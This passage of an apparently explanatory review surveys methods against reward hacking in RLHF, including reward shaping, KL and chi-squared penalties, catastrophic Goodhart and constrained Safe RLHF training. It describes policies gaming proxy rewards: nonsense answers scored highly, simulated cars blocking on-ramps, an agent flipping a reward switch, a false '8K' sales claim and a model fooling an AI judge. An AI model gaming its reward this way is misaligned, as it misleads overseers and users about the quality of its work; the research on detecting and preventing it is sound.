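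They tested this by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on human preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, repeating the training with many KL weights. When they combined the two goals, the transformed reward gave better results at every level of KL divergence, while the policies trained on raw scores got worse as they moved further from their starting point.

The main evaluation used a larger reward model that the policy was never optimised against, so it could reveal when the policy exploited quirks of the smaller reward model. But both models were trained on the same preference data, so they would tend to share the annotators' errors.

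### Testing PAR against seven alternatives

Fu and colleagues worked with Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, then ran PPO against a reward model that picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared answers from before and after PPO, so a 50% win rate means no change. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and are adjusted for judges' tendency to favour long answers. The middle column gives results after one epoch, or one pass through the roughly 33,000 training examples.

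| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| PPO, unshaped | 0.10% | 70.48% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.67% | 70.03% |
| Separating length from quality in the reward model (ODIN) | 0.00% | 68.96% |
| Penalising large scores while training the reward model | 0.00% | 69.44% |
| Standardising | 0.03% | 69.88% |
| Clipping | 0.00% | 70.55% |
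| Min-max scaling | 66.98% | 68.95% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 72.24% |
| PAR | 70.81% | 69.43% |

The unshaped policy lost nearly every comparison. Its reward kept rising while its writing deteriorated badly. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it replied with a passage about "enchanting architectural mosaics". PAR won 70.81% of the time. Its answers were about a third longer than the original model's, while the unshaped policy's were more than twice as long.

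Clipping and standardising did no better than leaving the reward alone, which makes sense because their limits rise with the policy's scores. Fixed limits helped more; in separate runs, lowering a ceiling on the raw score reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate. The unshaped, standardised, clipped and log-sigmoid runs all began to deteriorate once the raw proxy reward reached about 6. Moskovitz and colleagues had already used constraints to keep rewards near the level where deterioration begins.

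A fixed limit wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking, either. A sigmoid that was steepest 3 points above the reference, instead of level with it, also kept rewards between 0 and 1, but the policy improved more slowly at first and still hacked the reward later. This sigmoid gave the largest rewards for progress in the region where the reward model was becoming unreliable. The log-sigmoid's poor result is harder to explain this way, since its top is as flat as PAR's. The obvious difference is that the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a few very bad answers can still produce very large negative rewards.

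### A longer window, not a higher peak

The last column of the table comes from the January 2026 version of the paper, and it changes what the experiment shows. Here the researchers saved each policy ten times during the epoch and kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate on their own test prompts. Unshaped PPO scored 70.48% and PAR 69.43%. All the methods fell between about 69% and 72%, and the log-sigmoid came first. (PAR's final checkpoint scored slightly higher than its "best" one because the choice was made on different prompts from the benchmark's.)

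So unshaped PPO had already produced a policy as good as PAR's before further training ruined it. PAR gives developers a longer period in which they can stop training and still have a good model, but Fu and colleagues say it doesn't improve peak performance. When they trained for two epochs, min-max scaling and WARM also deteriorated, while PAR kept its high win rate.

PAR is much more useful to a team that can only test occasionally, because finding the best checkpoint requires a good measure of quality throughout the run. On this evidence, a team with a reliable judge and frequent tests would lose nothing by using the raw score and stopping early. Both teams would have to stop the run eventually, since the researchers expect reward hacking in any sufficiently long run, even with PAR.

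The arithmetic supports them. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.005. Under PAR, raising the score from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016 to the reward, but dividing that by 0.005 gives about 3, and e³ is about 20. An ideal optimiser would therefore still increase the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by a factor of about 20. PAR's flattening at high scores slows optimisation in a run of ordinary length, but with such a weak KL penalty it doesn't much change the policy that training would eventually reach.

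PAR's curve also bends rather late. The researchers compared the reward model's predicted win rate with the judge's, and the two agreed well until the prediction passed 0.8, when the judge's win rate dropped suddenly. For a single answer, a prediction of 0.8 means a lead of about 1.4 points over the reference, and there PAR's curve is still 64% as steep as at its steepest point. PAR therefore keeps rewarding higher scores, though less and less, well past the point where they stop meaning better answers.

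### Does a bounded reward work by steadying the critic?

Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make the returns vary more, which makes them harder for PPO's critic to predict. Large critic errors then give the policy large, erratic updates. This explanation depends little on how accurate the reward model is. In their runs, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR than without it.

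Their proofs support this less than they appear to. They prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. But the experiments used γ = 1, which makes that limit infinite. A simpler argument gives a finite limit for any γ. Ignoring the small KL terms, the return lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. They also prove that the sigmoid gives the least noisy updates among rewards with the right average. But they define "the right average" as the sigmoid itself, so the result shows that using a probability is better than flipping a coin with that probability, not that the sigmoid is the best curve.

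*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) provides separate evidence that an unsteady critic can destabilise training. The researchers trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training accuracy should have reached nearly 100%. Training was unstable when updates relied partly on the critic's predictions, because nothing stopped the critic from predicting returns below 0 or above 1. Forcing the predictions into that range made training stable. Bounding the reward is therefore not always enough to keep the critic's estimates sensible.

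A bad critic can't be the whole explanation for over-optimisation, though. The rewards in the maths experiment were accurate, so that instability was a training failure, not reward hacking. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the proxy reward kept rising as the answers got worse, so the reward model was giving high scores to nonsense. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with best-of-n sampling, which has no critic. The critic may well affect how quickly a policy reaches the bad answers, but the reward model has to score them highly first.

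Results with GRPO, which has no critic, were also mixed. In the January version, GRPO on raw scores showed no reward hacking. Its win rate slipped late in training, but so did the proxy reward. PAR did slightly better than raw scores. A later version extends the tests to four base models and four training algorithms, including A2C, an older method that also trains a critic. The effect under GRPO was again smaller, and mixed.

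Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's smaller effect under GRPO to the missing critic, but GRPO's normalisation also reduces that effect. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so standardising or min-max scaling the rewards beforehand changes nothing. It can also cancel PAR's flattening of high scores. If a group contains just two answers, with scores of 4 and 6, GRPO turns them into −1 and +1 with or without PAR. If a third answer scores 0, the gap between the top two after GRPO's normalisation is 0.80 on raw scores but only 0.07 with PAR. PAR can therefore reduce the incentive to gain the last few points of reward only while the group still includes some mediocre answers.

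PPO can have the same problem. Many implementations, including the one Fu and colleagues used, divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch. Qi and colleagues argue that updates should shrink as a policy approaches its best, and that this division magnifies the small differences that remain. When they removed it, training reward stayed about the same and results on unseen problems improved. A developer who adds PAR to keep tiny gains from driving training should check that a later step doesn't magnify them.

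### Shaping the reward while the model writes

A reward can also steer a model without training it. In inference-time alignment, a program adjusts the probability of each next token as the model writes, favouring tokens that seem likely to lead to a high reward. Different users can then apply different rewards to the same model.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, model the search for the best reward in this setting as a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a choice and a follower then makes its best response. The leader supplies the reward, and the follower is the language model, which balances that reward against a KL penalty. The leader wants the user to get good answers, and may supply a reward that differs from the user's real preferences if that leads to better answers.

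In their example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Using those values as the reward, with a KL weight of 1, raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the neutral answer's share to 69% and the user's average value to 1.69.

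If rewards must stay between 0 and some limit B, the best scheme gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The right threshold for each prompt is the average value the user ends up with. An answer better than that average raises it, so the leader should make that answer as likely as possible, while a worse answer should get nothing. In practice, the researchers estimated the threshold from ten sampled answers or candidate tokens and replaced the sudden jump with a sigmoid, B·σ(α(r − m)), where m is the threshold and α sets the steepness.

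This resembles PAR but mostly has the opposite effect. PAR's curve is never steeper than 0.25, so it always shrinks differences in the raw score. One of the settings that worked best here, B = 15 and α = 1, has a slope of 3.75 at the threshold, so it magnifies differences between middling and good answers almost fourfold and flattens out only above that. In the two-answer example, the rewards of 0 and 3 have exactly the same effect as keeping the original values and cutting the KL weight to a third.

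The researchers tested the threshold scheme on two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with two steering methods. In every comparison, the shaped reward led to a higher average score from the reward model than the unshaped reward did. With Llama on one dataset, for example, the average was −0.24 without steering, 1.87 with the unshaped reward and 2.04 with the shaped reward. A plain ceiling was less reliable. With one steering method, it lowered the score from 3.10 to 2.96 because it treated excellent and acceptable answers alike, while the threshold scheme raised the score to 3.37.

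Most of this tests only the proxy. The theory takes the reward model's score to be the user's real preference, so a higher score counts as success by definition, and the limit B is the only allowance for the score being wrong. The researchers did run three checks that go further:

- GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as better than or equal to the unshaped ones 66.8% of the time on average. Ties count as successes, so the unshaped answers could also have passed 50% by the same measure.
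- They added random noise to the reward that steered the model and scored the answers with the clean version. The shaped reward lost almost nothing. But the danger comes less from random noise than from consistent errors that a policy can find and exploit.
- They steered with one reward model and scored with another. Where the two were closely related, the shaped reward raised the average from 3.20 to 3.40. With a less similar pair, which disagreed on 40% of comparisons, it rose only from −4.58 to −4.52.

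The last check is the most informative, and it suggests that much of the gain depends on the particular reward model. In a separate experiment with the unshaped reward, stronger steering raised the reward model's score, but the win-or-tie rate against the unsteered model fell below 40%. This didn't happen with a tight ceiling on the reward for each token. The researchers ran the main comparisons at a steering strength chosen to be below the point where reward hacking begins, so those results don't show how well the threshold scheme would work above that point.

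### Learning the shaping in advance

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes a different approach, called MeRLa, in which a second network learns what to add to the reward. This network has fewer than a million parameters. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces a bonus. Before any reinforcement learning, it trains on 64 kinds of task, learning to help the total reward separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Two further terms in its training encourage it to spread the rewards out and to stay close to potential-based shaping. The network then stays fixed, and its bonus is added to the reward with a weight of 0.3.

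On LLaMA-3-8B, adding the bonus to GRPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8%. It also raised accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 44.5% to 53.4%.

Chu argues that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but acknowledges that this holds exactly only if the bonus has exactly the potential-based form. A bigger gap is that the proof treats the potential at the end of an answer as outside the policy's control, although the policy wrote the answer. If that final potential is not zero, almost any bonus for a finished answer has the required form, including a harmful one. If it is zero, GRPO cancels the bonus, as it does any exact potential-based shaping. A bonus that improves GRPO's results this much must therefore be changing which answers training favours.

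That may be good if the network has learned something about quality that the reward model missed, but it means the case for MeRLa rests on its results and not on the theorem. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should design shaping and protection against hacking together. A learned bonus shows why, since the second network can have its own blind spots.

MATH accuracy provides some evidence beyond the proxy, because the problems have correct answers that don't depend on any reward model. AlpacaEval measures another model's preferences. MATH accuracy is close to the intended objective for someone who wants maths problems solved, but it is weak evidence of honesty or good advice. The comparisons also use finished models from a single 8-billion-parameter base. They show that the bonus made those models better, but they don't test whether it would delay the point at which further training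 makes them worse.

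## Does keeping the model close to its starting point protect the goal?

The experiments with bent rewards also used a KL penalty, which acts on the policy instead of the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a reward model usually learns from responses written by the reference model or a similar one, so the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

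### The penalty and its best policy

For a single prompt, the KL divergence between the policy π and the reference model π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which adds the reward model's score at the end of the response and spreads the penalty over the tokens. Each token costs β times the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.

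Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy has the form used earlier to compare bent and raw rewards:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

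average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy does not affect β log Z, and the last divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy.

The same policy also solves a different problem, in which a developer sets a limit K on the KL divergence and maximises average reward within it. The standard method subtracts β(KL − K) from the reward, with β as a Lagrange multiplier. Since βK is a constant, the solution has the same form, with β chosen so that the divergence equals K. A small increase in K increases the maximum average reward by about β times as much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

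### How an error breaks through

Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.001, and the reward model scores it 5 points above all the others. The best policy depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of the response | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 6.43 |

Giving this response every time would move the policy log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from its starting point. At β = 1 the penalty for doing so would be 6.9 points, more than the gain of 5, so the policy moves only part of the way. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be about 3.5 points, and the policy gives the response most of the time. The response's probability passes 50% once β falls below about 0.72. If the reward model gave the 5 points by mistake, a modest cut in β turns a rare fault into the usual answer.

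The KL penalty restrains common faults less than rare ones. Suppose the reference model already makes the false 8K claim in 20% of chats, and the claim scores 2 points more than an honest reply. At β = 1, the best policy makes it in 65% of chats, with a KL divergence of 0.47 nats. That is slightly less than the divergence needed to raise the rare response to 13%. The penalty mainly limits behaviour that is rare in the reference model, so it gives little protection against faults that the model already shows fairly often.

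Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that when a reward only passes or fails an answer, two responses with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities, because they have the same value of e^(r/β). If a tenth of the starting model's accepted answers to a prompt are wrong, a tenth of the accepted answers will still be wrong at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, using 64 prompts and a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all the prompts shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, though results varied widely between runs. With three times the learning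 rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. Because the prompts share the model's parameters, rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt makes the same answer more likely on others, while each rejection makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when each prompt had separate parameters.

A penalty can also be too weak to matter. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against an AI judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. One possible explanation is that, under the formula, even β = 0.1 lets a one-point error multiply a response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

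### When rare errors are enormous

A larger β doesn't always protect the goal. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. How much a KL penalty can help depends on how often extreme errors occur.

A distribution has a light tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as some exponential as x grows, as it does for the normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are an example of a heavy tail, since a single day can outweigh months of ordinary trading.

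If the reference model's proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average proxy reward by any amount while its KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero. In the proof, the policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. Those responses score at least t, so they add roughly c points or more to the average. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the reference model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light one, where the probability is e^−t.

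| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy with the heavy tail behaves like the reference model 99,999 times in 100,000. The other response is so overrated that it lifts the average by 10 points or more by itself. If true value has a light tail, such a small divergence can barely change its average. The proxy reward therefore rises without limit while the true value stays where it was, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

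The formula for π* also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z is then infinite for every β. No best policy exists, however strong the penalty. The result doesn't prove that training will find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that a fixed β would lead to both high reward and high divergence, which might still bring real improvement. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, because a policy can then gain more reward by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

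They also prove that lowering β raises the true value without limit if error and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit. Independence is the demanding assumption, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, true value follows a normal distribution, and the errors are large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores all go to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting more and more strictly for proxy reward brings the average true value back to where it started.

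To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the model about 13 nats from its starting point and raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

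This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and a light-tailed reward doesn't strictly prove that the error is light-tailed. The finding also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality are linked. For example, the features that make a reward model overrate a response may also make the response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

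A bounded reward rules out the infinite case, but it can still misrepresent the developer's goal. If a developer limits how low a stock-trading agent's reward can go, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, which leaves the agent no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

### A correlation that breaks

*Correlated Proxies* starts from how people choose proxies. A traffic planner might reward a few self-driving cars for raising the average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. When trained in a traffic simulator, the cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. This sped up the traffic already on the motorway but left other drivers stuck on the ramps indefinitely.

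The paper therefore calls a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues used, because it allows the two rewards to differ greatly on behaviour that the base policy never shows. It still requires a correlation at the start, so if satisfied customers in the original shopping chats were no better off than dissatisfied ones, the ratings would not count as a proxy.

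The correlation gives a lower bound on the true reward. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a leftover part with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A new policy may have earned some of its proxy gain from the leftover part, but only up to a limit, which depends on the chi-squared divergence

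χ² = the average of π/π_base − 1 over the new policy's behaviour.

The leftover gain can't exceed √(1 − r²) × √χ², so

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and a policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy, the true gain is at least 0.33 standard deviations when χ² is 1.5. When χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, which does not rule out harm. The bound leads to a training objective that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, with a larger multiple for a weaker correlation.

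Chi-squared grows much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare response more likely, because it averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. In the earlier example, raising the overrated response from 13% to 96% multiplies the KL divergence by about 13, from 0.5 to 6.4, and chi-squared by about 55, from about 17 to 914.

The paper also recommends comparing the situations two policies reach, not just their individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but over time the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. This shift barely affected a penalty on individual actions, but it did affect a penalty on glucose levels. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two comparisons are the same. They differ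 when a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because small changes in each message can add up in the same way.

The researchers trained policies in five settings and measured the true reward, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. For the chatbot, the researchers used a larger reward model's scores in place of the true reward.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato-watering game |
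|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

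Every penalty did far better than no penalty. Comparing situations rather than actions mattered most for glucose, where the penalties on actions left patients no better off than the base policy did. The evidence for choosing chi-squared over KL in chatbots is weak, because its lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between repeated KL runs. The table also shows each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually can't observe.

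Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that the original guarantee is too weak against a badly chosen proxy. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy for the worst of them. With both rewards rescaled as before, this gives

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

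The subtraction under the last root accounts for the drift needed to raise the proxy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² of 1.5, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.33 to 0.38. Liu and colleagues found better worst-case results than the original method in five environments. Both bounds need an estimate of r, and neither covers behaviour that the base policy never shows, for which the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

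### Penalising unfamiliar responses directly

Distance from the reference model is only a rough guide to where a reward model is reliable. A policy can move far from the reference model and still produce text similar to the reward model's training data, or move only slightly and produce text unlike anything in that data.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to map the region where the reward model is reliable. They trained a reward model with a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's own training responses. They call a token unsupported if this output gives it zero probability, though any practical version needs a cut-off because a network's probabilities never quite reach zero. During PPO, they assigned unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and left the values of supported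 tokens unchanged.

In a test of this idea, the proxy agreed with a larger "gold" reward model on 75.91% of comparisons involving fully supported responses and 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. When used to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes, the method reached a higher gold reward than an ordinary KL penalty and four other baselines. It also avoided over-optimisation at KL distances where the ordinary penalty did not.

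Even among supported responses, the proxy got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, so a policy can still exploit its errors. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model and doesn't correct preferences the model learned wrongly. Every token in "Yes, this set is 8K" would probably count as supported, because it is an ordinary sentence in a shopping chat.

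In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure how unfamiliar a response is in the reward model's latent space, which represents each response as the list of numbers the model computes before scoring it. They trained the reward model to keep information that predicts preferences and discard the rest. In this space, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay far from the reference model's responses. This pattern did not appear reliably in a standard reward model.

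Their penalty is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that cloud, √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)), where s is the response's position, μ is the average position and Σ records how widely the reference responses spread in each direction. The penalty therefore grows faster in directions where the reference responses vary little. Unlike a KL penalty, which penalises unusual wording directly, it doesn't increase if the wording leaves the response's position unchanged.

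The comparison of the two penalties used the same reward model for both, four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts, the latent-space penalty won 51–62% of comparisons and lost 13–17%, with the rest tied. On harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking had been more common, the benefit was much smaller, with 30–33% won and 24–28% lost. GPT-4 also labelled the hacked responses in the analysis that motivated the method, so both that analysis and the final test could miss any hack that GPT-4 doesn't recognise.

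### What a limit on drift prevents

In the earlier example, the response with probability 0.001 could also have been an excellent answer that deserved its 5 extra points. The best policy at β = 1 would still give it only 13% of the time. Whatever the value of β, a good answer and a bad one with the same starting probability and the same score end up equally likely.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested how serious this problem is in four small grid games. In one, the agent should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but it can flip a switch that makes the game report a large reward for rocks. For each game, the paper took a safe reference policy, a policy that hacked the reward and an ideal policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any penalty weight would rank the ideal policy above the other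 two.

Suppose the safe policy earns an observed reward of 10, the ideal one 20 and the hacking one 50. The ideal policy is at a distance of 4 from the safe one, and the hacking policy is at 5. The ideal policy scores higher than the safe one only if the weight on the distance penalty is below 2.5, and higher than the hacking one only if the weight is above 30, so no weight makes the ideal policy score highest.

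The table shows how often a suitable weight existed across ten runs of each game. The researchers added randomness to each learned policy in two ways. The "soft" version made higher-valued actions more likely, and the "near-greedy" version took the best action except for an occasional random move.

| Policies and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
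| Soft, KL or √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |

In most cases, a penalty strong enough to stop the hack would also have kept the agent from the ideal policy. This tests the objective fairly, because even a perfect optimiser would have chosen the wrong policy. But the games gave very large rewards for hacking, and a language model's reference policy is often much closer to good behaviour than the reference policies in these games were. The results show that a suitable penalty weight may not exist, but not how often this happens in language models.

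Some developers have dropped the penalty where they trust the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models whose developers left it out for rewards based on fixed rules. A less drastic option is to reset the reference from time to time, so that the penalty measures drift from a recent version of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved results on a summarisation task. However, if the policy has already learned a hack, a reset makes that hack part of the new reference, and the penalty then makes it harder for the policy to unlearn it.

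Their method replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes as the model's parameters change. They argue that hacks often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the answer produces a large change in score. In one run, a small model learned to fool an AI judge of maths answers, and the gradient grew sharply as true accuracy collapsed. Penalising the gradient prevented the collapse, and it outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments.

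Ackermann and colleagues don't show that their method avoids broad regions where the reward is consistently wrong. For example, if most customers give top marks to any confident promise of an 8K picture, small changes in the promise barely change the score, so a penalty that discourages sharp peaks does little to discourage such promises.

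## How does a constraint differ from a penalty?

With a penalty, the developer fixes the weight on each violation. If the shopping assistant loses 0.5 points for each false product claim, training favours every false claim that gains more than 0.5 points in customer ratings, and the developer learns only afterwards how many false claims the assistant makes. With a constraint, the developer decides how often false claims are acceptable, and training searches for the penalty weight that keeps the assistant within that limit. The KL budget was a constraint of this kind, with β as the penalty weight.

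### The constrained problem

Researchers call the usual set-up of states, actions and rewards a Markov decision process. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) defines the constrained version by adding costs, each with a limit. Costs add up over an episode, as rewards do. A policy is feasible if every expected total cost is within its limit, and the goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

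This definition allows costs to occur long after the actions that cause them. For example, an episode could last a month and count a returned television as a cost. The language-model methods below use a narrower version, in which a cost model scores each response as soon as the policy has written it.

With one cost, the standard way to solve the problem uses the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

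where R is the policy's expected reward, C its expected cost, d the limit and λ ≥ 0 the Lagrange multiplier. The policy tries to make L as large as possible, while λ moves to make it as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, a larger λ lowers L without end, so the policy can't afford to stay there. If the policy is under the limit, the λ that makes L smallest is zero, and the policy keeps its full reward.

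### Two responses and one limit

Suppose a policy chooses between response A, with value 1 and cost 1, and response B, with value 0.6 and cost 0. The expected cost must not exceed 0.2. If the policy picks A with probability p, its expected value is 0.6 + 0.4p and its expected cost is p. The best policy therefore picks A 20% of the time and has an expected value of 0.68.

No fixed penalty weight reliably produces that mixture. With a weight of λ on the cost, A is worth 1 − λ and B is worth 0.6. If λ is below 0.4, the policy always picks A, and the cost is five times the limit. If λ is above 0.4, it always picks B, and the value is 0.08 lower than the mixture's. At exactly 0.4, every mixture of the two scores the same, so training may not settle at 20% A. The optimal multiplier is also 0.4, and it gives the rate at which the best value rises as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from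 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the best value by 0.04.

A KL penalty makes the choice less abrupt. Suppose the reference model picks A and B equally often and the KL weight β is 0.1. The best policy then has odds of A to B of e^((0.4 − λ)/0.1), so a fixed weight of 0.5 gives A 27% of the time and a weight of 0.6 gives it 12%. A weight of 0.54 gives 20%, which solves the constrained problem. With a KL penalty, a constraint and a well-chosen fixed weight lead to the same policy. But the right weight depends on the rewards, the costs, the reference model and β, so developers have to find it again whenever they change any of these.

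### The primal-dual loop

Primal-dual training finds the weight during the run. The policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Measure the reward and the cost of each response.
3. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, with the usual KL penalty.
4. Add s × (average cost − limit) to λ, where s is a step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

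The table shows the results of running this loop on the example with β = 0.1 and s = 0.5, assuming each policy update reaches the best policy for the current λ.

| Round | λ | Share of A | Cost above limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98.2% | 0.782 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.391 | 52.2% | 0.322 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 17.9% | −0.021 | 0.542 |
| 4 | 0.542 | 19.5% | −0.005 | 0.539 |

In real training, a policy update takes only a few gradient steps, and a noisy sample of responses supplies the average cost.

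*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty can hold the average cost to the limit if it applies only to the excess above that limit. In the example, any weight above 0.54 on the excess makes 20% the best choice, because the penalty is zero once the policy is within the limit. The developer then needs only a large enough weight, though a very large one makes training jerky around the limit.

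### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied this approach to language models. They had annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, because asking for one overall preference forces annotators to weigh the two against each other, and different people do this differently. For the question "How to become a serial killer", for example, a complete answer is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. Annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

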